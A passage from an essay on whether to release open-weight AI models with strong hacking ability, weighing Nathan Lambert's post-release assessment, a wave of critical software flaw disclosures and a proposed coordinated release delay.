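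Lambert, who has long defended open models, tried to check the worst predictions against what had happened. In April, Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. Early this autumn, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, Lambert saw little evidence of great harm. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April.

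A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called Black October. In one case, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, had to schedule emergency fixes for two critical flaws after details leaked, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by his view, but admitted he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period in which the industry has to change how it works with software.

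Lambert's evidence counts against the most alarming forecasts, but it can't show that an open release in April would have been harmless. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had had months to use Mythos Preview, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws. The first weeks after GLM-5.3's release may have been quiet partly because of this head start, which Lambert considers unnecessary. Victims also seldom know which model an attacker used, so some harm from open-weight models could have gone unrecognised.

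The two sides disagree less about when to publish a model than about whether to publish it at all. Withholding a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would now achieve very little and would deprive people of a useful tool. The more important decision is what to do with the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability. Delaying its release by three to six months would hold back researchers and businesses somewhat, but they would still get the model, and a hospital would have time to make offline copies of its records. No developer has an incentive to wait that long alone, and the companies best placed to agree on a common delay are mostly in China.
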